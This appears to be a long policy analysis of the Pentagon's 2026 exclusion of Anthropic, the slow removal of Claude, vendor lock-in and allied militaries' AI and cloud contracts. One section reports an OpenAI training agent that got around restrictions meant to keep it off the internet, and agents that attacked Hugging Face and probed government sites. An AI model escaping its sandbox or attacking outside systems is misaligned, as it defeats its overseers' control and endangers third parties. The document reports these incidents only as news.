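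Contractors now face a narrower restriction because Lin's injunction blocks the § 3252 designation and the boycott. The § 4713 designation remains in force, and two clauses in the federal purchasing rules set out contractors' duties under it. FAR 52.204-29 requires a company to make a "reasonable inquiry" before it states in a bid that it will not supply or use excluded products. Under FAR 52.204-30, it may not provide or use them in performing the contract, and it must check the government's contracting website, SAM.gov, for new exclusion orders and report any excluded product it finds in its work.

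Suppose a company writes radar software for the Navy, and the Navy has added the Anthropic exclusion to the contract. Neither the company's engineers nor its subcontractors can use Claude for that work. The marketing department can still use Claude to advertise the company's weather app, but the company should keep records showing that the Navy work is separate, because it may have to prove this.

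Lawyers disagree about how much of the exclusion already applies. According to Mondaq's analysis, a contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer gives specific written direction. The National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal order on SAM.gov, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had also suggested that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a government contract, a restriction that may exceed its powers under the statute.

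A cautious company will probably remove Claude from all its defence work, even if it could rightly object that a notice is missing, because it could lose a contract while arguing about it.

### How far does the ruling reach?

Supporters of the government see the designation as a decision about reliability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued after the California ruling that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). On this view, Anthropic was free to do both, but the Pentagon did not have to build its systems on a model that might refuse an order. Katsas similarly wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

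Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered the reliability argument in May by telling the judges that the government could just not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This works well for direct purchases, but less well when Claude is a component of another company's product, as it was in Palantir's Maven. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still receive Claude from a contractor.

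An exclusion that covers subcontractors solves that problem, but the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had ordered in January might too. A contractor bound by that language could not deliver a model with Anthropic's two bans attached. The change would have taken months to reach existing contracts and would not have removed refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude. Hegseth could still have discussed this alternative with Congress before calling an American company a security risk.

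The facts in the opinion support a narrow reading of the ruling. The majority had evidence of past refusals and an argument about an operation, and a war was in progress. A later court could hold that § 4713 applies only where there are concrete signs that a product may fail when the military needs it.

The majority's definition covers almost every software seller, because any software company can "arrange, operate, or control" its product. According to Steptoe, the majority also said that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing its contract terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

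Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers how the ruling would apply to two other firms: a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, and a cloud company that threatens to cut off service if the government does not pay its bills. The case for excluding the contractor is weak, because it is withholding workers, not manipulating a product. The case for excluding the cloud company is stronger, because it controls a service that the military may need at any moment. The Pentagon would still have to show a risk to national security, but a court as deferential as this one might accept a short memo as proof.

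An ordinary disagreement over price probably falls outside the ruling, because price does not affect what the product does, but a limit on use could fall within it. For example, a maker of drone software might agree to every military use abroad but insist on a ban on flights over American protests. Even if its software had never failed and it had never refused an order, the Pentagon could treat those flights as a function that it might one day need and the company would deny. On the majority's reasoning, the company could then lose its place in other contractors' products as well as its own contract.

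The ruling therefore allows the government to do more than decline an unreliable product, but does not allow it to exclude a company simply for bargaining. This gives the Pentagon strong leverage over suppliers that try to restrict use, and that leverage can be effective even without a formal designation. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Anthropic had enough money and other customers to fight two lawsuits at once, but a small company that depends on defence contracts would probably accept the clause.

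## Can a military change suppliers once it depends on one?

Hegseth signed Anthropic's exclusion four days after he announced it, but removing Claude from the Pentagon's classified systems took more than seven months. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 2026 the military and national security agencies were reportedly using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The removal is therefore rare evidence of how long a large military takes to replace a frontier model it relies on.

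### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon missed both of its own deadlines for removing Anthropic's products. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February 2026 allowed six months, which ended on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended on 2 September.

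In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC found no clear reason for the delay, according to its article, available on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* attributes the same statement to a spokesperson.

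Michael did not say whether his 90 per cent was a share of systems, users or work. For example, if a command moved nine little-used summarising tools and left one that its analysts use all day, it could claim 90 per cent while most of its work still ran on Claude.

Accounts also conflict on which part was hardest to replace. Michael said in September that all the work in Palantir's Maven had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the military was still using Claude in the week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought this embedding explained why removing Claude was slow, because such tools "are not just plug and play".

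Both accounts may be partly right. The BBC's article does not say that the late use was in Maven, and Palantir may have moved most Maven users to other models while some teams kept Claude. But if the Pentagon was still testing replacements for Maven in June, the change there is very unlikely to have been complete before the summer.

Cyber work may also have been difficult to move to another supplier. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff kept using Claude, including the powerful Mythos models, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". In May Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and patch flaws in software. On 20 November an interviewer asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also excluded supply chain activities and the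 uses Anthropic refuses to allow. This answer is narrower than the October statement and would not rule out defensive cyber work. Michael may have been speaking loosely on television, but his answer makes it uncertain whether every use has ended.

Neither Michael nor the BBC's sources gave a figure for the cost. Michael said the transition had "been great", while a former senior defence official recalled "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools. Other companies bore some of the cost. Steptoe reports that the Pentagon told certain contractors to remove Anthropic's products from some of their systems and deliverables. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that firms relying on Claude face disrupted service as well as legal risk. These companies will presumably try to recover the expense by charging more for later work.

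Conditions for the change were fairly good. Claude kept working throughout, Anthropic had offered to help with the move, and three rival developers were available. So the Pentagon could keep using a product it had declared a security risk until it had a replacement, even during a war. If a supplier went bankrupt, or someone discovered that an enemy had tampered with its model, the military might have to stop using the model the same day.

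Michael admitted in September that it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". His reason was that any developer can fall behind. If the Pentagon's only supplier had done so, soldiers would have had worse tools than were available elsewhere.

### Layers of lock-in

Supplier lock-in is dependence so deep that changing supplier would take too much time or money, or sacrifice too much capability. It builds up separately in each layer of a system. For example, an intelligence team might use Claude within Maven to turn satellite detections and other reports into one-page briefs for commanders. Officials often used the technology for such briefs, according to a person who had been shown Maven by Palantir. The table shows what the team and its suppliers would have to do to replace each layer. The ratings are estimates.

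| Layer | Work needed to change it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Send the same requests to another developer's model | Easy, if an approved one is already on the network |
| Prompts and tuning | Rewrite the instructions and repeat any extra training on military material | Moderate, and greater with every tool the team has built |
| Trained staff | Learn what the new model does badly | Moderate |
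| Security approvals | Clear the new model and its hosting for secret data | Slow, often months |
| Cloud | Move the data and the connected programs to other data centres | Hard |
| Data formats | Convert the records and keep the links between them | Hard |
| Integrator software | Rebuild the map, the target lists, the approval steps and the connections to other military systems | Hardest |

The model is easy to change because programs use all language models in roughly the same way, by sending text and receiving text. An engineer can often redirect the requests to a new model quickly, and it will produce a brief at once.

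The brief may be worse, though, and the software will not report an error. The team's prompt, the standing instruction sent to the model with each request, might contain two pages of rules on how to express doubt. Claude followed them because someone had spent weeks adjusting the wording. Another model given the same prompt may shorten "probably a launcher" to "a launcher". The team can find out only by running old cases through both models and comparing the results, which is part of the retesting that any change of model requires.

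Useful features make this layer harder to replace. ChatGPT Mil centres on "chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs", according to a Pentagon press release quoted by Vincent. Custom GPTs are versions of the chatbot that users set up with their own instructions and documents. A supply unit with 40 custom GPTs would have to rebuild each one if it moved to Gemini, and the people who made them may have been posted elsewhere.

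Staff also have to relearn what to check. An analyst who has used one model for a year may know that it confuses local time with Greenwich time, and correct for it without thinking. The replacement may get times right but confuse two villages with similar names. Until the analyst notices this, the new model can be more dangerous than the old one, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

If no replacement is ready, changing suppliers takes at least as long as the security approval. Defense One reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before its launch on GenAI.mil, even though it would handle only unclassified data. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for classified work. Officials can shorten an approval by waiving some checks, which reduces the supply risk but adds a security risk.

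How hard it is to change cloud companies depends partly on the AI supplier. If several cloud companies host a model, a military can move between them and keep using it, but if one company provides both the model and the data centres, the military may have to replace both. Years of drone video are also harder to copy to a new cloud than a few thousand documents, and the programs that search the video may use functions that only one cloud has.

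### Several models on one integrator's platform

The Pentagon is trying to avoid lock-in mainly by adding more models. In August, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, an official told Vincent that the department would build "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". This policy makes it easier to switch models, which were already the easiest part of the system to replace.

Maven shows the limits of this policy. Its users can now choose Grok or newer versions of ChatGPT, but they reach both through software that Palantir operates. Adding more models would protect the military if one developer failed, but not if Palantir did. If Palantir had a long outage, or fell out with the Pentagon as Anthropic did, the models might still run, but analysts would lose the map, the combined sensor data and the target lists, without which a language model has little to work on.

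The Pentagon has changed Maven's main technology partner once, when Palantir replaced Google in 2018, but Maven was then mainly a tool for searching drone video. A new integrator would now have to reproduce Maven's targeting, logistics and munitions functions, and its links to the allies who use it to share intelligence with the United States. More than 100,000 people would still be using the old system during the change.

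There is still a good argument for a single integrator. Palantir can connect a new model to Maven once, for everyone. If every command had built its own platform, each would have had to remove Claude separately, and some would probably still be doing it. A company that depends largely on defence work also has less reason to stop supplying the military than one that sells mainly to businesses and the public. But relying on one integrator gives it a strong position in price negotiations, because both sides know how long it would take to replace it.

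### When a supplier pauses its own models

A supplier can also interrupt the supply for safety reasons unrelated to its military customers. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further, as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, an article on India.com.

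Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and tool use means letting it search, execute code or operate other programs. Read literally, the sentence could cover a military agent that uses one of OpenAI's most capable models to search a database. OpenAI probably meant its own research. When it paused work in July, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it wrote that the inference it stopped was "in research clusters". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes both pauses as halts to development. But neither that report nor the statement quoted by India.com mentions the military, so it is unclear whether the September pause affected any military service.

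Even a pause limited to research delays the next model. OpenAI says that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that it expects to have to "hit pause" again. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos in June and described itself as "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. Hegseth's rule requires new models to reach the military within 30 days of public release, so it does not speed up a model that its developer is holding back.

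Whether a supplier can stop a model already in military use depends on who runs the model. Anthropic says it could not switch off Claude on classified systems. OpenAI hosts its models in the cloud and runs its own filters, so it could probably suspend its service more easily.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, who supports the bill. If it became law and applied to models on military networks, developers would have to keep a power that the Pentagon treated as a danger when it suspected Anthropic of having it.

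A pause in service can also protect the military. An agent that gets around network restrictions would do far more harm on a command's network than in a training exercise, and the developer may be the first to learn of the fault. A commander most needs warning and an older version to use in the meantime, and a contract could require the developer to provide both. But the older version may have the same fault, and someone would then have to decide whether to use it anyway or go without.

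### Remedies and their costs

Michael told CNBC in May that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, and that the Pentagon had since "made sure that we had multiple different providers", Newsmax reports. Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon choice and some bargaining power, but not necessarily a backup. Michael says the models have "different attributes depending on the mission". If analysts use Grok when they are in a hurry and ChatGPT for longer assessments, the Pentagon still has only one supplier for each job, and losing either would interrupt work.

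A second model is a real backup only if it can do the same task and has its own approval, prompts, test results and trained users. This nearly doubles the preparation for each task. The extra work makes sense for a task that can't stop for a month, such as finding missile launchers, but not for drafting award citations.

Having several suppliers also helps less when they all have the same problem. Other AI companies have disclosed incidents like OpenAI's, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower development. If the leading developers paused together, the Pentagon could not get newer models by switching between them. The number of suppliers could also shrink. Harris and Cho mention concerns that the government's treatment of Anthropic will have a chilling effect on American AI companies, and a developer that fears exclusion may prefer not to sell to the military.

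**Open-weight models.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, so that customers can run the model on their own computers. NVIDIA and Reflection, two of the firms in the May announcement, make models of this kind, which Michael has called a priority because he wants an "American alternative" to China's. Another advantage for the Pentagon is that once it has a copy, the developer cannot withdraw, suspend or change that copy, and military engineers can retrain the model if it refuses legitimate requests.

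The Pentagon would then have to do the work it now pays a supplier to do. It would need chips, data centres and people who can run the model, repair it and defend it against attack. The head of the Pentagon's AI office says computing power is already short. A downloaded model does not improve unless someone retrains or replaces it, so the military would still depend on NVIDIA or Reflection for the next version. Adversaries can download the same weights and search for as long as they like for inputs that mislead the model. A military that trains refusals out of a model also becomes fully responsible for judging which of them were useful.

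An open-weight model is probably most valuable as a reserve. It would only have to do the essential tasks well enough while the military found another supplier, even if it did not match the best commercial model. But the military would still depend on companies for other parts of the system. If the Pentagon ran NVIDIA's model on NVIDIA's chips inside Maven, it would still depend on NVIDIA for the chips and Palantir for the Maven software.

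**Rights to data and interfaces** would reduce dependence on the integrator, which adding more models does not. The contract would entitle the government to export all its data in a documented format and to connect other companies' programs to the platform. The value of these rights depends on how precisely the contract is worded. Under a loosely worded clause, an integrator could comply by handing over a list of four million detections that left out which radio signal belonged to which vehicle and which officer had confirmed the match. A new integrator would then have to reconstruct much of what made the data useful.

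Most of the cost comes at the start. An integrator that makes it easier for a customer to leave will want a higher price, and the government needs its own engineers who can check whether an export is complete. These rights also cost much less if the government asks for them before a platform has 100,000 users.

A military can practise losing a supplier by switching off a headquarters' main model without notice during an exercise and having staff continue with the backup. Observers would record how long the staff took to return to their normal output, which prompts failed and how many errors got into the briefs. A more demanding version would also switch off the integrator's platform, so that staff had to work from exported data.

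Rehearsals take staff time and disrupt part of an exercise that commanders wanted for something else. They also require a working backup, so they quickly expose a second supplier that exists only on paper. The Pentagon now has a figure to improve on: removing Claude took 220 days from Hegseth's announcement to the statement that use had ceased, with a cooperative supplier and the old model still running.

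## What changes when the supplier is in another country?

The Pentagon buys most of its AI from American companies, which are subject to US courts and Congress. A military that buys abroad has much less power over its supplier, and the supplier's government may be able to stop the supply or demand the customer's data. Some buyers try to limit these risks through the contract or by keeping the system in their own country. Others buy from a domestic company, even if its product is weaker.

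### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Israel has bought cloud services from American companies on two very different sets of terms. Microsoft's terms let the company stop a use it objected to, and it did so in September 2025.

According to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call alleged in early August 2025 that an Israeli military surveillance agency used Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agency was Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit. Amnesty International describes a system that collected, replayed and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

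Nine days after The Guardian's article, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct a formal review with help from an independent technical consultant. It also said that its standard terms prohibit customers from storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that the review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers examined Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information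 Microsoft could not access. The description of the recordings therefore still depends on the journalists' sources.

Anthropic says it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude on classified networks. Microsoft had the files in its own data centres, yet it acted only after a newspaper report. Few governments would rent storage from a company that searched military files for violations.

Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to the services 50 days after The Guardian's article, and the unit had no control over the date. The Pentagon set its own timetable for removing Claude and took 220 days.

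The withdrawal covered only certain subscriptions. Smith wrote that Microsoft would continue to protect Israel's cybersecurity, and Amnesty International notes that the company still supplies the ministry with other products. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. If the unit did move the data, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance.

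### The Nimbus contract

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Israeli finance ministry documents leaked to The Guardian, including a final version of the contract, and from people familiar with the negotiations. According to +972's report on this material, republished by the Indian news site The Wire, Israel expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the occupied West Bank and Gaza, so it made two unusual demands.

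A term in Israel's contract with Google and Amazon reportedly bars the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaks their terms of service. If Microsoft's contract had included such a term, the company could not have withdrawn its services without breaching the contract.

The other demand concerns foreign courts and governments, which can order a company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. Davies and Abraham reported in *Israel/OPT* (2025) that the companies agreed to a secret code called the "winking mechanism". According to The Jerusalem Post, the company sends Israel's finance ministry a payment that reveals which country demanded the data. The amount is reportedly based on that country's telephone dialling code, so 39 would mean Italy.

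Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations. A final contract is good evidence of what the parties agreed, but it does not show that either company has sent such a payment. A company that sent one while under a secrecy order could be breaking the law of the country that issued the order.

The contract's ban on restrictions protects Israel from Google's and Amazon's own objections much better than from a decision by the US government. Both companies remain subject to American law, whatever they promise Israel. If Congress prohibited American companies from providing cloud services for a particular kind of surveillance, Google and Amazon would have to stop, and Israel could at most claim damages.

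### Britain and Palantir

The British Ministry of Defence uses Palantir's software every day to support operations and analyse data. A Conservative government signed a three-year agreement in 2022, worth £75 million according to ITPro's *MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal*. The successor agreement runs from April 2026 to March 2029 and is worth £240.6 million, according to the ministry's official notice, *UK5* (2025). The average annual cost rises from about £25 million to about £80 million, though the new agreement may cover more software.

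Between the two agreements, in September 2025, the defence secretary, John Healey, signed a wider partnership with Palantir. The company promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, make London its European defence headquarters and help small British firms sell in the United States. In return, the government would look for defence work worth up to £750 million over five years, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. Some of that work would contribute to the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking sources of intelligence to weapons, for which the government promised "a large and diverse supplier ecosystem".

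The ministry awarded the £240.6 million agreement without a competition. It argued that only Palantir can license and fully support the architecture its data analysis runs on. A new supplier would have to rebuild that architecture and have it approved again for secret data, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff. Switching would also disrupt current operations and make it harder to work with NATO allies.

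Luke Pollard, then minister for defence readiness and industry, named two legal grounds in a written answer on 17 February (Pollard (2026), in *Ministry of Defence*). The first applies when only a particular supplier can do the work and no reasonable alternative exists. The second covers existing services that would be disproportionately difficult to move to another supplier. Two weeks later, Pollard gave continuity of critical capabilities as the reason for using the second.

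The ministry has a strong case on the second ground. It says that leaving Palantir would mean rebuilding almost everything above the raw data. But each renewal adds more software and more trained users, which strengthens the legal case for awarding the next contract without competition. A British company that could match Palantir on a new project might never get to bid, because the ministry would always be buying for an existing project.

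### Parliament's objections

When MPs questioned Pollard about the agreement on 10 February 2026, many of their questions were about Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, whose firm, Global Counsel, had Palantir as a client. Mandelson had attended a meeting between the prime minister and Palantir in Washington a year earlier. Pollard said that Healey alone had made the decision and that Mandelson had no influence on it.

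Other MPs asked how Britain could leave Palantir. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, cited the ministry's own notice as evidence that it was "entirely locked into a contract" with a company that was raising its price. Asked twice for an exit strategy, Pollard replied that the data was sovereign, that the ministry kept all contracts under review and that it wanted more British AI companies to work in defence. The debate, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), includes no date or budget for leaving Palantir and no replacement for it.

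Clive Lewis, a Labour MP, urged the government to move away from Palantir and said the Swiss army had rejected it on security grounds. But Switzerland is neutral and has much less need than Britain to share targets with American forces. Pollard's best argument in reply was that Britain would buy abroad where no British provider could do the work, or where a foreign one could do it "faster, better or cheaper". Palantir's software had proved useful in Ukraine, and British troops might need it before a domestic company could build something comparable.

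Donald Trump had threatened to annex territory belonging to a NATO ally, and Calum Miller, another Liberal Democrat, feared that using a foreign supplier could let British data reach the White House. Pollard replied that the data stays in the United Kingdom under the ministry's control, and that Palantir cannot change the system without the ministry's consent.

This arrangement gives some protection against American demands for the data. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets US authorities demand data that American providers possess or control, even when the data is abroad. The ministry's contract is with Palantir Technologies UK, a London company owned by an American one. If Palantir holds no copy of the data and has no independent access to it, an American court has little to demand from it. The extent of the protection depends on what Palantir's engineers can see when they maintain the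 software, which the notice does not cover.

Publishing the contract should have answered some of these questions. British law gives departments 90 days to publish a contract or state their reasons for withholding it. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reported that the ministry had done neither as of 12 November 2026, more than six months after the deadline. An official blamed an "admin error" and promised a redacted copy.

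Palantir's total income from Britain's Ministry of Defence has been hard to establish. The Financial Times found that the ministry paid the company £282 million in the decade to March 2026, while published contracts totalled £95.9 million, according to Delo.ua's *Минобороны Британии тайно заплатило компании Palantir на $240 млн больше официальных отчетов*. At least one secret contract explains part of the gap. More than 80 per cent of the money was for contracts awarded without open competition.

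Palantir also led a review of how the ministry buys software. The review recommended less scrutiny of new deals and the expansion of existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright, according to documents that Amin and Geoghegan published in *Revealed* (2026). Expanding existing contracts without competition helps the company that already has the largest one, although a supplier's advice has some value because it knows which purchasing rules waste time.

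In June the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large providers. Its report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), covers the whole public sector, including Palantir's contract with the National Health Service. Computer Weekly reports that the committee asked the government to explain why the defence contract was awarded without competition. The committee also argued that Palantir is not the only company that can connect public bodies' data. This is more plausible for hospital records than for live military operations, where a replacement must also work with the Palantir systems used by the United States and NATO.

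### Google's cloud in Britain

In September, Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to build a "sovereign cloud" for the British defence ministry's sensitive data. Its press release does not state whether other companies could bid.

The cloud is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet or to Google's ordinary cloud. The computers are in Britain, the ministry controls the data, and Google is hiring a dedicated British team to manage the technology. If Google's head office decided to stop serving the ministry, it could not just disable an account, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, but it could stop providing new software and withdraw its staff.

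The ministry's choice of cloud has already limited a later purchase to one possible supplier. In 2026 the ministry wanted air-gapped devices that could run decision-support and targeting software close to the fighting and connect to its main cloud. The requirement matched a Google product that the telecoms company BT had the exclusive right to provide, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026).

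Australia signed a similar agreement with Google in December 2025. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) promised that an air-gapped cloud would deliver "key sovereign capabilities" and "ongoing upgrades". The upgrades come from Google, so Australia controls where its data is stored but still depends on an American company to keep the system up to date.

### NATO, France, Germany and China

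NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven in March 2025 and said it had taken just six months to go from defining the need to buying the system. Because American forces already used Maven, the choice also made it easier for allies to work together. But the purchase makes it harder for members to choose another supplier. Britain cited NATO's Palantir systems among its reasons for not changing supplier, and other members will probably face the same argument.

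France has a framework agreement for its armed forces with Mistral, a Paris company that develops language models. The main reason is that the defence ministry can run the models on infrastructure France controls. The main drawback is that Mistral's models have usually been weaker than the best American ones, although the difference matters less for summarising a maintenance manual than for finding flaws in software. Because Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, France could keep running those models even if the company failed or a foreign buyer took it over.

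Germany has a domestic supplier in Helsing, a Munich company that develops AI for drones and combat aircraft. Such software often runs on the weapon itself, so no cloud company can interrupt it during a mission. Germany still needs a platform that combines data from many sources, as Palantir's does. A country that builds its own has to wait for it, and in the meantime its officers work with older tools or with less help from allied systems.

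China's armed forces buy AI almost entirely from domestic state-owned defence groups, private companies and universities. In 2025 the military issued procurement notices for systems based on models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer. Such notices show what a military wants to buy, but they are weaker evidence of what works in service. A foreign government cannot withdraw a DeepSeek model, and no Chinese company is likely to impose limits that the armed forces reject. However, the supply is not wholly Chinese, because DeepSeek trained its best-known models on chips from the US company NVIDIA. The United States has restricted exports of NVIDIA's most advanced chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers have had to use weaker or domestic chips, or find ways around the controls.

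The table compares the arrangements. The entries for NATO, Germany and China are partly inferences from how such systems normally work.

| Arrangement | Who hosts the system | Who can switch it off | Whose law applies | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Microsoft | Microsoft, partly in the Netherlands | Microsoft, which did so | Israeli and American; also Dutch and EU law for data stored there | Microsoft, until it ended the services |
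| Israel, Google and Amazon | Google and Amazon | The companies, but the contract reportedly forbids them to restrict use | Israeli and American | The companies, on Israel's behalf |
| Britain and Palantir | The ministry controls the underlying data system | The ministry; Palantir could end licences and support | British; also American for the parent company | The ministry, in Britain |
| Britain and Google | An air-gapped cloud in Britain, managed by a Google team | The ministry; Google could withdraw staff and updates | British; also American for the parent company | The ministry, in Britain |
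| NATO and Palantir | Probably NATO | NATO; Palantir could end support | NATO's contract; also American for Palantir | Probably NATO |
| France and Mistral | Infrastructure under French control | The French ministry; Mistral could withhold new models | French and EU | The French ministry |
| Germany and Helsing | Often the drone or aircraft itself | Probably the German military | German and EU | Probably the German military |
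| China and domestic firms | The military or Chinese companies | The Chinese state | Chinese | The Chinese state |

### What "sovereign" means

In the British contracts, "sovereign" mainly refers to data. The data stays in the country, the ministry decides who may use it, and the supplier needs permission to change the system. UK Defence Journal quotes Pollard's promise that the data will be "freely available across the MOD" and to the wider supply chain. If the contract guarantees access to the data in a usable format, Palantir would be easier to replace.

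Britain's ownership of the data does not cover most of what turns the data into a working system. In the House of Lords, Lord Fox asked whether Britain was outsourcing a sovereign capability even if the data remained protected, according to UK Defence Journal. The ministry's notice supports his concern, because if only Palantir can fully support the architecture, Britain needs an American company's help to use data it owns.

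MPs on the technology committee want the government to define technological sovereignty more clearly and identify where Britain needs its own capabilities. They call Palantir's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness" (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). In July the committee warned that British scientists could lose access to foreign AI "at a whim", citing recent American restrictions (*UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). That report is about research, but a military customer could face the same kind of restriction.

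Suppose the US government, in a dispute with Britain, forbade American companies to support British military systems. On the first day, the Ministry of Defence would still have its data, and Google's air-gapped cloud would probably keep running. Palantir's software might too, unless its licence needs regular renewal. But the British staff who manage Google's cloud work for an American company and might have to stop. Within weeks, the ministry would be missing security fixes for newly discovered flaws. After some months, it would need spare parts and chips, most of which are American designs made in Asia. It would also have no new AI models, while its adversaries kept improving theirs.

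French officials would be better off in a dispute like this because they could keep running Mistral's models and get new ones. But Mistral relies heavily on NVIDIA chips, so France would still depend on the United States for part of its military AI, even with a fully French model. An American export ban would limit how quickly Mistral could train a successor.

A military can prepare for a cut-off without building everything at home. It can keep spare hardware and train its own engineers to run the system. It can also require the supplier to deposit its source code with a third party, which would release the code if the supplier stopped providing support. These measures cost money every year, and the source code is of little use if the ministry's staff have never worked with it. An American ban could also cover the deposited code, so the third party would have to be outside American control.

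## Do people still decide on the use of force?

The Pentagon says that people still decide. In June 2026 an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, contrasts this with an unpublished targeting doctrine that the military approved in April. The doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' AI may require "completely autonomous systems". Both accounts can be accurate, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But a person in the loop controls a strike only if they can check what the AI proposes.

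### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main written rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself once activated, even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

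Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely the operator chose the target. If an officer picks out one column of enemy tanks, which is a specific group, and fires missiles that home in on it, the missiles are semi-autonomous. If she sends drones into a valley to attack any tank of a certain model, which is not a specific group, the drones are autonomous. OpenAI's July principles would therefore permit what the Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon, because they allow people to set just the type of target, the place and the time.

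The directive requires both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the international talks on these weapons, the US government called the term flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. It also argued that human judgment does not require manual control. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not resolving this ambiguity when it revised the directive.

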